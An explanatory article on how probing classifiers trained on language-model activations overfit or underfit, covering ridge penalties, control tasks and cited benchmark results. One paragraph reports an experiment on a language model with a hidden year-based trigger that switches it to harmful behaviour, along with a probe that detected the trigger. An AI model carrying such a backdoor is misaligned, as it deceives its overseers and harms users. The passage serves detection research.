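# Overfitting and underfitting in probes trained on neural network representations

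## What a probe is and how it can fit too much or too little

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network, called the probed model. They keep the probed model's weights fixed while they train the probe. A typical probe takes a language model's representation of a word, which is the vector of numbers the model computes for that word at one layer, and predicts the word's part of speech. If the probe labels new words correctly, researchers usually conclude that the model encodes parts of speech at that layer.

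A conclusion drawn from a probe's score can be wrong because the probe has its own weights. A probe overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold in the data the conclusion is about. It underfits when it fails to recover information that the representation contains. In both cases, the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the probed model.

### Origins

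*Probing Classifiers*, a survey by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to two 2015 papers on classifiers trained on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted linear classifiers at successive layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, to predict the same classes. The error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so the falling error shows that the class becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract. Most probing results likewise concern how accessible a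 property is to a particular kind of probe.

The other common name, "diagnostic classifier", comes from a group in Amsterdam that used it in a 2016 workshop paper and then in Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time, to work out bracketed sums such as (5 - (2 + 3)). The network could keep a running total, or it could solve each bracket separately and store the partial results. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the intermediate values each strategy requires from the network's 15 hidden units. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. They concluded that the network roughly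 follows the running-total strategy. They chose linear classifiers because a more powerful classifier might do part of the arithmetic itself.

Belinkov cautions that, even when a probe is perfectly fitted, a high score shows that a property can be extracted but not whether the network uses it. Whether the network uses the property matters less when the aim is detection, and developers now also run probes as monitors on deployed language models, using the activations to flag harmful requests or outputs.

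### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes parts of speech. She runs sentences from an annotated corpus through the frozen model, saves the vector for each word at a chosen layer, and pairs it with the word's label from the corpus. Storing the vectors makes the later steps faster, since a probe may need many passes over the same data. Alain and Bengio could pass about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 saved examples a second from disk.

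Next she divides the pairs into three sets. She fits the probe's weights on the training set and uses the development set (also called the validation set) to choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. She should use the test set only at the end, to compute the score she reports. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that a third set is needed because a researcher who chooses settings by their test scores can overfit the test set too, and then has no other data that would reveal it. In language work, researchers usually keep each sentence whole within one set, because the model computes a word's vector from its sentence. Many words therefore occur in more than one set.

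Fitting the probe means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss on the training set. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Finally, researchers score the probe on the test set. With many labels, they normally use accuracy, the share of correct answers. For yes-or-no properties, they often report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no threshold above which a score counts as "yes".

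### Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer

A linear probe computes

p = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the representation, W is a matrix of weights with one row for each label, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. A probe with one hidden layer, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), computes

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂)

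where g replaces every negative number with zero. Without g, the two matrices would collapse into one and the probe would be linear again. With it, the probe can separate labels along bent boundaries that no linear probe can draw.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared linear and MLP probes on a set of 45 part-of-speech labels. For a representation of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe has 45 × 1,024 weights and 45 offsets, or 46,125 parameters. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units has 1,024 × 1,000 + 1,000 parameters in its first layer and 1,000 × 45 + 45 in its second, or 1,070,045 in total. With 10 hidden units, the MLP has 10,745 parameters, less than a quarter as many as the linear probe. A "simple" probe can therefore mean one that is linear or one that has few parameters, and the two do not always coincide.

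A linear probe also has the practical advantage that its cross-entropy loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. Alain and Bengio gave the lack of convexity as a reason against using multi-layer probes, whose results can depend on their random initial weights.

### Capacity and how to limit it

The capacity of a family of probes is the range of labellings it can fit. One way to gauge it is to replace the true labels with random ones and see whether the probe still fits them. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to capacity. *Generalization* notes that the range of values the parameters may take also matters, and that a model whose weights must stay small is less complex than an unrestricted model with the same number of parameters.

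The size of the representation also affects whether a probe overfits. Alain and Bengio probed another image network, Inception v3, in which some layers produce hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, 426,320 in one case. They kept a random 1,000 from each layer, partly to save storage. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless.

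Regularisation is the general name for techniques that reduce overfitting, mostly by holding capacity down. The ridge penalty adds a cost to the training loss, so that the probe minimises

cross-entropy + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. As λ grows the weights shrink, and at very large values the probe gives nearly the same answer for every input. The penalty is also called L2 regularisation, and a closely related procedure is called weight decay. Dropout sets a random fraction of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step, which keeps the prediction from depending on any one of them. A rank limit splits the matrix W of a linear probe into a product of two thinner matrices, so that all 45 label scores depend on, say, 10 intermediate numbers. With 1,024 inputs, that limit cuts the linear probe to 10,735 parameters.

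Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually when the loss on the development set stops falling. In Hewitt and Liang's default set-up, the learning rate halves after each pass through the data without a new low in development loss, and training ends after four such passes in a row. They also tried a fixed limit on the number of training steps.

### Three kinds of overfitting

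Overfitting in the textbook sense appears as a gap between the training score and the test score. A probe that labels every training example correctly but does little better than chance on the test set has fitted noise. A researcher who reported its training score would claim that the model encodes a property when it may not. Reporting the test score avoids that error, but a low test score can lead the researcher to conclude that the property is absent when the probe has overfitted and a better regularised one would have found the property in the same vectors.

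A probe can also score well on the test set by memorising a separate label for each word. If "table" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe only has to identify the word from its vector and apply the label "noun" that it learned in training. The researcher then mistakes an encoding of the word's identity for an encoding of its part of speech.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures how much probes memorise individual words. The study splits the training sentences at random into two halves and trains the probe on only one. It then compares the probe's accuracy on "seen" test words, which occur only in the half used for training, with its accuracy on "unseen" test words, which occur only in the other half. Because chance alone decides which half a word falls into, the two groups are otherwise comparable, and a difference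 in accuracy points to memorisation. The probed model translates Czech into English. The probes read either its static word embeddings or its encoder output states, which vary with the sentence, and the MLP probe has 512 hidden units.

| Representation and probe | 50 training sentences: seen / unseen (%) | 30,000 training sentences: seen / unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 93.5 / 88.0 |
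| Word embeddings, MLP | 98.5 / 76.6 | 98.4 / 94.2 |
| Encoder output states, linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 95.8 / 95.9 |
| Encoder output states, MLP | 97.7 / 93.3 | 97.7 / 96.1 |

On word embeddings, the linear probe scores about 24 points lower on unseen words than on seen ones after training on 50 sentences, and still more than 5 points lower after 30,000. On the encoder output states, the gap never exceeds 5 points, and for the linear probe it disappears with the full training set. The Prague researchers concluded that the stronger classifier memorises more. Their figures support this for the encoder output states, but on word embeddings the linear probe has a larger gap than the stronger classifier because it does worse on unseen words. The comparison also rests on rarer words and provides almost no evidence about common ones, because a word that occurs in n training sentences falls entirely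 into a given half with a probability of about (1/2)ⁿ.

A probe can memorise its training data and still score well on both training and test data, so ordinary precautions do not catch memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that regularising a probe until the gap between its training and test scores narrows is not enough. They proposed testing how much a probe can memorise with control tasks, which give each word a random label.

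A third failure is that a probe learns a quirk of its training data, which a test set from the same source can't reveal because it has the same quirk. For example, if the false statements in a dataset all mention a city and the true ones don't, a probe that only detects cities will pass a test on held-out examples from that dataset but fail on statements about chemistry. A researcher who concluded from the test that the model encodes falsehood would lack evidence for it, and anyone who used the probe as a monitor would miss false statements that don't mention a city. The statistical theory behind test sets doesn't protect against this failure, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Generalization* states that without this assumption, or a milder substitute, nothing follows about performance on new data.

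Some probes still work after such a distribution shift. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on a language model with a hidden trigger. The model behaved normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully if it gave the year as 2024. The experimenters built a linear detector from the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. These prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The experimenters' explanation was that the trigger moved the activations so far that many directions would have separated the two groups, and that a subtler behaviour might be harder to find.

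### Three sources of underfitting

The usual sign of underfitting is that training and development errors are both high and close together. One cause is a probe of the wrong form. If a property holds when exactly one of two features is present, no linear probe can predict it from those two features, even though the representation contains both. The Prague figures suggest a milder case. On word embeddings, with 30,000 training sentences, the linear probe correctly labels 88.0 per cent of words that were not in the training data, and the MLP 94.2 per cent. Memorised labels therefore cannot explain the difference. Some of the information is evidently in the vectors in a form that the linear probe misses.

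Too much constraint can make a probe underfit. A very large regularization strength λ, a rank limit of two for 45 labels, or stopping after a few training steps can keep the probe from fitting even its training data. The remedy is to loosen the constraint and watch the score on the development set.

A probe trained on too few examples can overfit them and therefore recover too little of what the representation holds. After training on 50 sentences, the linear probe on word embeddings gets 98.5 per cent of seen words right but only 74.3 per cent of unseen words. After 30,000 sentences, it gets 88.0 per cent of unseen words right, so the vectors contain information that the probe missed when trained on only 50. Belinkov remarked in 2021 that the effect of the size and composition of probing datasets had received little study.

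All three causes lead to a false claim that the model does not encode the property. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the information is missing from the hidden state. Barez and colleagues write that low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and they list inferring absence from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

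Many researchers rank layers or models instead of making absolute claims, hoping that a probe's faults affect them all equally. Belinkov reports that in a few studies the ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the probe. But the ranking can also depend on how many of the test words were in the probe's training data. In the Prague experiment on parts of speech, with linear probes and 50 training sentences, static word embeddings scored 98.5 per cent on seen words and encoder output states scored 90.5. On unseen words, the embeddings scored 74.3 per cent and the output states 87.3.

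## Few labelled prompts in thousands of dimensions: shuffled labels and the ridge penalty

A linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when it has fewer training examples than its input vectors have dimensions. Many studies of language models have this few examples, because researchers write a few dozen or a few hundred prompts by hand while the models' vectors have thousands of dimensions.

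Frank (2026) demonstrated the problem with 48 prompts in the preprint *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Half concern subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and half are matched controls. Frank ran them through nine open-weight models and probed the vector at the last token (word or word fragment) of each prompt. That vector has 4,096 dimensions in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The probe was a ridge classifier, which codes the two labels as 1 and −1, fits them by least squares with a ridge penalty, and classifies a prompt by the sign of the prediction. Frank fixed the penalty strength λ at 1.

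The probe labelled all 48 training prompts correctly at every layer Frank tested, in all nine models. This is weak evidence that the models have a special representation of political sensitivity, because in Qwen3-8B the same kind of probe also scored 100 per cent on food against technology, science against history, and geography against music, with 16 prompts for each pair. Frank then shuffled the labels of the 48 original prompts at random 200 times, retraining the probe each time. From layer 3 of Qwen3-8B onwards, the probe fitted the shuffled labels perfectly too.

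Frank cross-validated the probe by splitting the prompts into six groups, training on five and testing on the sixth, and repeating this until each group had served as the test set. Accuracy on shuffled labels fell to about 50 per cent, or chance, while accuracy on the real labels ranged from 73 to 100 per cent across eight models. A probe guessing independently on 48 prompts would score between about 36 and 64 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, so luck is a poor explanation even for the lowest score on the real labels.

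A probe that fits shuffled labels still performs at about chance on held-out prompts, because one prompt's random label carries no information about another's. In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, however, a word keeps its random label in the test set, so a probe can score above chance by memorizing the labels of words it saw in training.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can fit random labels. A set of points with two labels is linearly separable if a flat boundary can put all the points with one label on one side and all the rest on the other. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, which means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent, where d is the number of dimensions. For N such points and boundaries through the origin, he showed that

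number of separable labellings = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d − 1

Adding an offset to a probe raises d by one. For the four corners of a square, d is then 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that the probe can fit. Four points have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and the two that the probe cannot fit are those in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

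Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a linear probe can fit random labels, which equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a probe with no offset and d = 768, the vector size in many smaller language models, the probability is as follows.

| Number of points | Probability that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| 768 or fewer | exactly 1 |
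| 1,000 | 1, to within less than 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 1,536 | exactly 0.5 |
| 2,000 | less than 10⁻²³ |

With 1,000 points there are 999 tosses, which give 499.5 heads on average with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count above 767 would be 17 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,536 points there are 1,535 tosses, and by symmetry the chance of at most 767 heads is exactly one half. With 2,000 points the average is 999.5 heads, and 767 or fewer is more than 10 standard deviations below it. The chance of at most 767 heads therefore falls from almost 1 to almost 0 around N = 2d.

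Frank's 48 prompts are far below that point. With 4,096 dimensions, the sum in Cover's formula includes every term, so each of the 2⁴⁸ possible labellings, about 281 trillion, has a linear boundary that fits it. A researcher therefore can't infer from perfect training accuracy which of those labellings the model represents.

Real activations need not be in general position. In the earliest layers, prompts that end in the same token can have nearly identical vectors, which may be why accuracy on the shuffled labels did not reach 100 per cent before layer 3. Rescaling the vectors, for example by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, does not change whether they are separable. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that separability survives any affine map that keeps distinct points distinct. For separability to count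 as evidence, a researcher needs well over two examples per dimension or a test on new data.

### Why an unpenalised probe has no finite solution

Separable data also causes trouble for logistic probes, the kind that minimise cross-entropy. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b)))

The quantity y(w · h + b) is the example's margin, which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. If the training data are separable, some w and b make every margin positive, and multiplying both by a larger number then reduces the loss on every example. An example with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31. Multiplying w and b by 10 cuts that to 0.000045, and multiplying them by 20 cuts it to about 0.000000002. The loss gets closer to zero without reaching it, so no finite weights minimise it. A training program returns the weights it has when it stops.

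Large weights make the probe's probabilities unreliable, because they are close to 0 or 1 even for examples the probe gets wrong. They do not lower accuracy by themselves, since accuracy depends only on the sign of w · h + b. But when margins are large, each example's loss is roughly exp(−margin), so an example with a margin of 5 influences the fit about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. A few borderline or mislabelled prompts can therefore determine the direction of the weights and where the boundary lies.

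A ridge penalty restores a finite solution. Suppose the probe minimises the average loss plus (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights), where the half is a common convention that only rescales λ. With all weights at zero, this total is log 2, or about 0.693, so its minimum cannot be higher. Since the average loss is never negative, the penalty at the minimum is also at most 0.693. For λ = 0.1, this limits the length of the weight vector to about 3.7.

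Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, say that a major advantage of regularisation is that it gives an estimate even when there are too few observations for an unpenalised one to exist. They cite Sur and Candès, who found that unpenalised estimates are biased when the number of examples is only proportional to the number of dimensions. So a researcher with slightly more data than the separability threshold still has a reason to use a penalty.

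### Ridge and early stopping as shrinkage

The ridge penalty shrinks some directions in the data much more than others. The effect is easiest to calculate for squared loss, the loss in Frank's probe. Any dataset can be rotated so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and each coordinate then has its own separate fitting problem. Consider one such coordinate with values x₁, …, xₙ, and let s² be the sum of their squares, which measures how much the data vary along it. The probe chooses the weight w that minimises

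Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (s² + λ). Without the penalty, the solution would be w₀ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / s². Therefore

w = w₀ × s² / (s² + λ)

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. It is close to 1 where the data vary a lot compared with λ, and close to 0 where they vary little.

Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, changes the weight at each step by −ηs²(w − w₀), so the remaining distance to w₀ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηs². If training starts at zero and stops after t steps, then

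w = w₀ × [1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ]

The table compares the two factors for a strong direction and a weak one, with η = 0.1.

| s² | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Stopped after 20 steps | Stopped after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.878 | 0.99997 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.095 |

After 20 steps, gradient descent has almost finished fitting the strong direction but has barely started fitting the weak one. In weak directions, the factor is approximately ηts² for early stopping and s²/λ for ridge, so stopping after t steps has about the same effect as a ridge penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). For 100 steps, this gives λ = 0.1, and the two factors for the weak direction are nearly equal. Training a probe for a fixed number of steps therefore constrains it even without an explicit penalty.

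This pattern of shrinkage reduces overfitting because label noise distorts the weights along weak directions most. If the noise has variance v, the unpenalised weight along a direction has variance v/s², which is 100 times larger at s² = 0.01 than at s² = 1. But if the model encodes a property along a weak direction, the penalty shrinks that weight too, and a strong penalty may make the probe miss the property.

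The same formula shows that the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations, which is why Frank's penalty did not stop the probe from fitting shuffled labels. Suppose the 4,096 numbers in each vector are about 1 in size. Their squares add up to about 4,096 for each prompt, and 48 prompts span at most 48 directions, so s² averages about 4,096 per direction. With λ = 1, the shrinkage factor is 4,096/4,097, which leaves the fit almost unchanged.

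### What a very large penalty does

For a logistic probe, setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

λw = average over the examples of (y × r × h)

where r is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label. With a small penalty and separable data, r is tiny for most examples and the ones near the boundary dominate. As λ increases, the weights approach zero. If the two classes are the same size, the offset b also approaches zero, so the probe gives each label a probability of one half and r approaches ½ for every example. The equation then becomes

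w ≈ (m₊ − m₋) / (4λ)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average vectors of the two classes. Increasing λ further makes the weights smaller without changing their direction, which is now the difference of class means. Every example contributes equally to it. Researchers often compute this direction outright, which requires no training.

If the classes differ in size and the penalty does not apply to the offset b, the direction is still the difference of means. But with nine negatives for every positive, b approaches −log 9 as the weights shrink to zero, so the probe classifies every example as negative. It reaches 90 per cent accuracy without detecting any positives. AUROC would still show how well the direction ranks the examples.

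Even with balanced classes, the difference of means can be the wrong direction. Suppose a representation has two coordinates,

h₁ = y + u and h₂ = u

where u is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The class means differ only in h₁, so the mean-difference probe ignores h₂ and classifies 84.1 per cent of examples correctly. A better probe subtracts h₂ from h₁, which cancels the noise and leaves y exactly. With squared loss averaged over many examples, the ridge solution gives h₂ a weight of −1/(1 + λ) for every unit of weight on h₁. At λ = 1 its accuracy is 97.7 per cent, at λ = 9 it is 86.7, and as λ grows without limit it falls to 84.1. More data would not help, since the penalty keeps the probe from using the second coordinate.

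### Tuning the penalty on six language models

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, measured how much the choice of λ matters. They wanted directions for steering, in which a researcher adds a probe's direction to a model's activations to change its output. Such a direction should classify accurately and stay roughly the same when the training data change a little. They tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on six sets of sentences, each set with two possible labels.

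Their probe is a logistic regression. They standardise each coordinate of the activations and try 100 values of λ, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples. They keep the value with the highest validation accuracy and refit the probe on the training and validation sets together. One comparison probe follows the same procedure with λ fixed at 1/n, near the weak end of the range. Another uses the difference between the class means and puts the boundary halfway between the two means. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all layers, all six models and five random splits of the data.

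| Dataset | λ fixed at 1/n (%) | λ tuned (%) | Difference of means (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 88.5 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Locations of cities, true or false | 91.5 | 92.3 | 88.3 |
| Common claims, true or false | 64.7 | 70.6 | 66.0 |
| CounterFact statements, true or false | 70.5 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
| Hate speech or not | 68.2 | 73.7 | 64.9 |
| Sarcastic or sincere headlines | 86.6 | 88.5 | 80.4 |
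| Average | 78.3 | 81.9 | 74.7 |

Tuning λ gained 3.52 points on average over the fixed value, and most of the gain came from the three datasets on which every probe did worst. On the common claims, even the mean-difference probe beat the lightly penalised one, so overfitting hurt performance more there than the crudeness of the mean-difference direction did. On the sarcastic headlines, however, the mean-difference probe scored 6 points lower than the lightly penalised one. No single fixed penalty suits both cases, which is the practical reason to choose λ on a validation set.

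Gao and colleagues also compared their tuned linear probe with xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method. The linear probe averaged 81.85 per cent and xRFM averaged 81.88. On these datasets, changing the strength of the penalty made more difference than switching from a linear to a nonlinear method.

The training data were checked for linear separability at 28 layers for each dataset. A linear boundary with no training errors was found in 152 of the 168 layer-dataset pairs. Of the six models, only Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B have 28 layers, so this check probably used just one of them. Some of the fits did not converge, and the count is presented as a diagnostic sign rather than proof.

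Cover's formula suggests that the probes would have fitted shuffled labels about as well. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,496 statements in the cities dataset and 6,000 in the common-claims dataset, so a 64 per cent training share is 957 and 3,840 statements. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives 0.23 training examples per dimension for cities and 0.94 for common claims. Qwen2.5-3B has the fewest dimensions of the six models, 2,048, and its ratios are still only 0.47 and 1.9. All the ratios are below 2, the ratio at which half of all random labellings are inseparable. The common claims were separable at 24 of 28 layers, yet the tuned probe labelled only about 70 per cent of new claims correctly.

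Fitting the training data too closely can hurt in another way on CounterFact. The dataset's statements often share a subject, and the main experiment assigned them to the training and test sets at random. When Gao and colleagues kept all the statements about one subject in the same set, the layer-average accuracy of the tuned probe rose from 75.4 to 79.4 per cent, and that of xRFM from 73.8 to 79.4, although a stricter split usually lowers accuracy. Accuracy probably rose because the dataset contains both true and false statements about the same subject. With a random split, a probe that has memorised "true" for a subject in training would get the false statement about it wrong in the test.

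### Stability and accuracy

To test stability, the researchers refitted each probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20 per cent of the training and validation examples. They then calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions, which is 1 when all the directions lie along one line and 0 when they are at right angles. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 with tuned λ, 0.81 with fixed λ and 0.99 for the difference of means. These figures would be lower for entirely separate datasets, because any two of the reduced datasets share about 80 per cent of their examples.

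The difference of means was thus the most stable direction, but its layer-average accuracy was 7.15 points lower than that of the tuned probe. Part of this gap comes from scaling rather than the size of the penalty, because the researchers computed the class means from raw activations but standardised the activations for their own probe. As λ goes to infinity, their probe's direction in the original coordinates approaches the difference of means with each coordinate divided by its variance. They did not test that direction, so the 7.15 points are only a rough guide to how much an excessive penalty reduces accuracy.

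Gao and colleagues explain the role of λ with a theory adapted from Salehi and colleagues. It assumes that the coordinates of the activations are independent and normally distributed, and that a logistic rule with one true direction generates the labels. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions p both grow without limit while their ratio δ = n/p stays fixed. The learned weights then split into a part of size a along the true direction and a part of size e at right angles to it, which is noise from the training sample. Accuracy depends on a/e. It is 50 per cent when the ratio is zero, and it approaches the best possible value as the ratio grows. Two probes trained on separate samples have a cosine similarity of about

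a² / (a² + e²)

If a is twice e the similarity is 0.8, and if a is three times e it is 0.9.

In this theory the penalty affects both accuracy and stability through the same ratio, a/e. The paper describes the effect as non-monotonic, so increasing λ helps only up to a point. It does not work out what happens as λ goes to infinity, but this can be found from the difference of means. The ratio levels off at c√δ, where c depends on the label noise and is at most 0.8. With noise-free labels, accuracy would level off at about 71 per cent for one example per dimension and 82 per cent for four. Under these assumptions, too large a penalty reduces accuracy but not to chance.

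In the theory, accuracy and stability both increase with a/e, so it cannot explain why the difference of means was the most stable direction but the least accurate. The likely reason is that the theory assumes independent coordinates. Under that assumption, the difference of means points along the true direction apart from sampling noise. Real activations are correlated, and in the example with h₁ and h₂ the difference of means converges to the wrong direction as the amount of data grows. A direction can therefore be stable because the probe underfits in the same way every time.

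The researchers tested the theory on real activations by changing the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Accuracies calculated from the theory had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. However, each combination had only six sample sizes, and the researchers picked the λ that gave the highest correlation. Because they varied the number of examples but not λ, the test supports the theory's implications about the amount of data more than those about the penalty.

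### Sparse features as an alternative to the penalty

A ridge penalty keeps every dimension and limits the size of the weights. A researcher could instead give the probe only a few inputs, each corresponding to a recognisable concept. Sparse autoencoders can provide these inputs. They are separate networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. If one feature already represents the property being probed, a probe on that feature should need few examples and have little room to fit noise.

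Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and detecting whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. They compared these probes with methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression with a ridge penalty, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

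For each task, they chose a method as a practitioner would, by picking the one with the best validation AUROC, and recorded its AUROC on the test set. They did this once with the sparse-feature probes among the candidates and once without them. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a sparse-feature probe had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. A method can score best on a validation set partly by luck, so extra candidates can make the final choice worse.

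The researchers had expected the advantage to appear under harder conditions. They cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, and in a separate experiment they varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Adding the sparse-feature probes did not improve results on average in either experiment. One possible reason is that selecting the features can itself cause overfitting, because with tens of thousands of candidates and a handful of examples, some features will differ between the classes by chance. Selecting very few features also risks underfitting, and with plenty of data the probes scored higher when they could use more.

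In the last of these experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped the labels of up to half the training examples. Flipped labels would also corrupt the validation set, so instead of using it to pick a method, they directly compared ridge-penalised logistic regression with a single sparse-feature probe. The sparse features again brought no average gain. Gemma-2-9B's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so an unpenalised linear probe could have fitted all 1,024 training labels, including the flipped ones. The baseline's ridge penalty may already have provided most of the protection against noise that the sparse features were meant to add.

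## Part-of-speech probes on ELMo: testing what a probe can memorise

A part-of-speech probe can do well on a held-out test by memorising a label for each word, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Choosing a regularisation penalty on validation data does not prevent this, since a memorised label helps as much on the validation sentences as on the training sentences. According to *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Bisazza and Tump found in 2018 that a probe can predict even a meaningless random feature of words when the same words occur in the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang used the same effect in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise.

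They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word from its spelling and passes it through two recurrent layers, which add information from the rest of the sentence. Most of their experiments use the first recurrent layer. The sentences come from the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which linguists have marked parts of speech and sentence structure. The training set contains 39,832 of them.

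### Building a control task

A control task has the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real task, but the experimenter picks a label at random for each word type (a distinct word), independently of the other types. Every word token (an occurrence of a word) gets the label of its type. The table gives an example for two short sentences.

| Word | Real label in "we walk the dog" | Real label in "the dog enjoyed the walk" | Control label in both |
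|---|---|---|---|
| we | pronoun | – | adverb |
| walk | verb | noun | preposition |
| the | determiner | determiner | verb |
| dog | noun | noun | verb |
| enjoyed | – | verb | noun |

The label of "walk" depends on the sentence in the real task but is the same in every sentence in the control task, so a control probe only has to recognise the word from its vector and recall the label. ELMo cannot have learned the control labels, because Hewitt and Liang assigned them to words at random. They drew them from the 45 labels of the real task, in proportion to how often each label occurs there.

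A probe cannot learn the random label of a word that does not appear in its training set. Its best possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occur in the training set, plus what it gains by guessing on the rest. If "we walk the dog" were the only training sentence and "the dog enjoyed the walk" the only test sentence, the probe could learn the labels of four of the five test tokens. With a one-in-45 chance of guessing the label of "enjoyed", the ceiling would be 80.4 per cent.

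Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, which accompanied the paper, illustrates the error that selectivity should expose. Suppose linguists distinguish three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but a model's vectors do not separate R from S. If the vectors also identify each word, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model separates R from S, when only the probe does.

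The second task concerns dependency trees, in which every word except the root points to a parent word. In "we walk the dog", "we" and "dog" point to "walk", and "the" points to "dog". The probe has to pick each word's parent from the words in the sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. They did not use fixed positions such as "seventh word" because some sentences are too short to have one.

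### Linear and MLP probes compared

For parts of speech, the researchers compared a linear probe with MLPs that have one or two hidden layers. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores word j as the parent of word i by computing

hⱼᵀ A hᵢ

where A is a matrix of about a million weights. The MLPs receive the two vectors joined end to end. By default, each hidden layer has 1,000 units and the probes have no dropout or weight decay. The "tuned" rows give the settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand to combine high accuracy with high selectivity.

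| Probe and settings | Parts of speech: real / control (%) | Selectivity | Dependency edges: real / control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 / 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 / 73.7 | 16.7 |
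| MLP, one hidden layer, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 / 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 / 93.1 | 0.7 |
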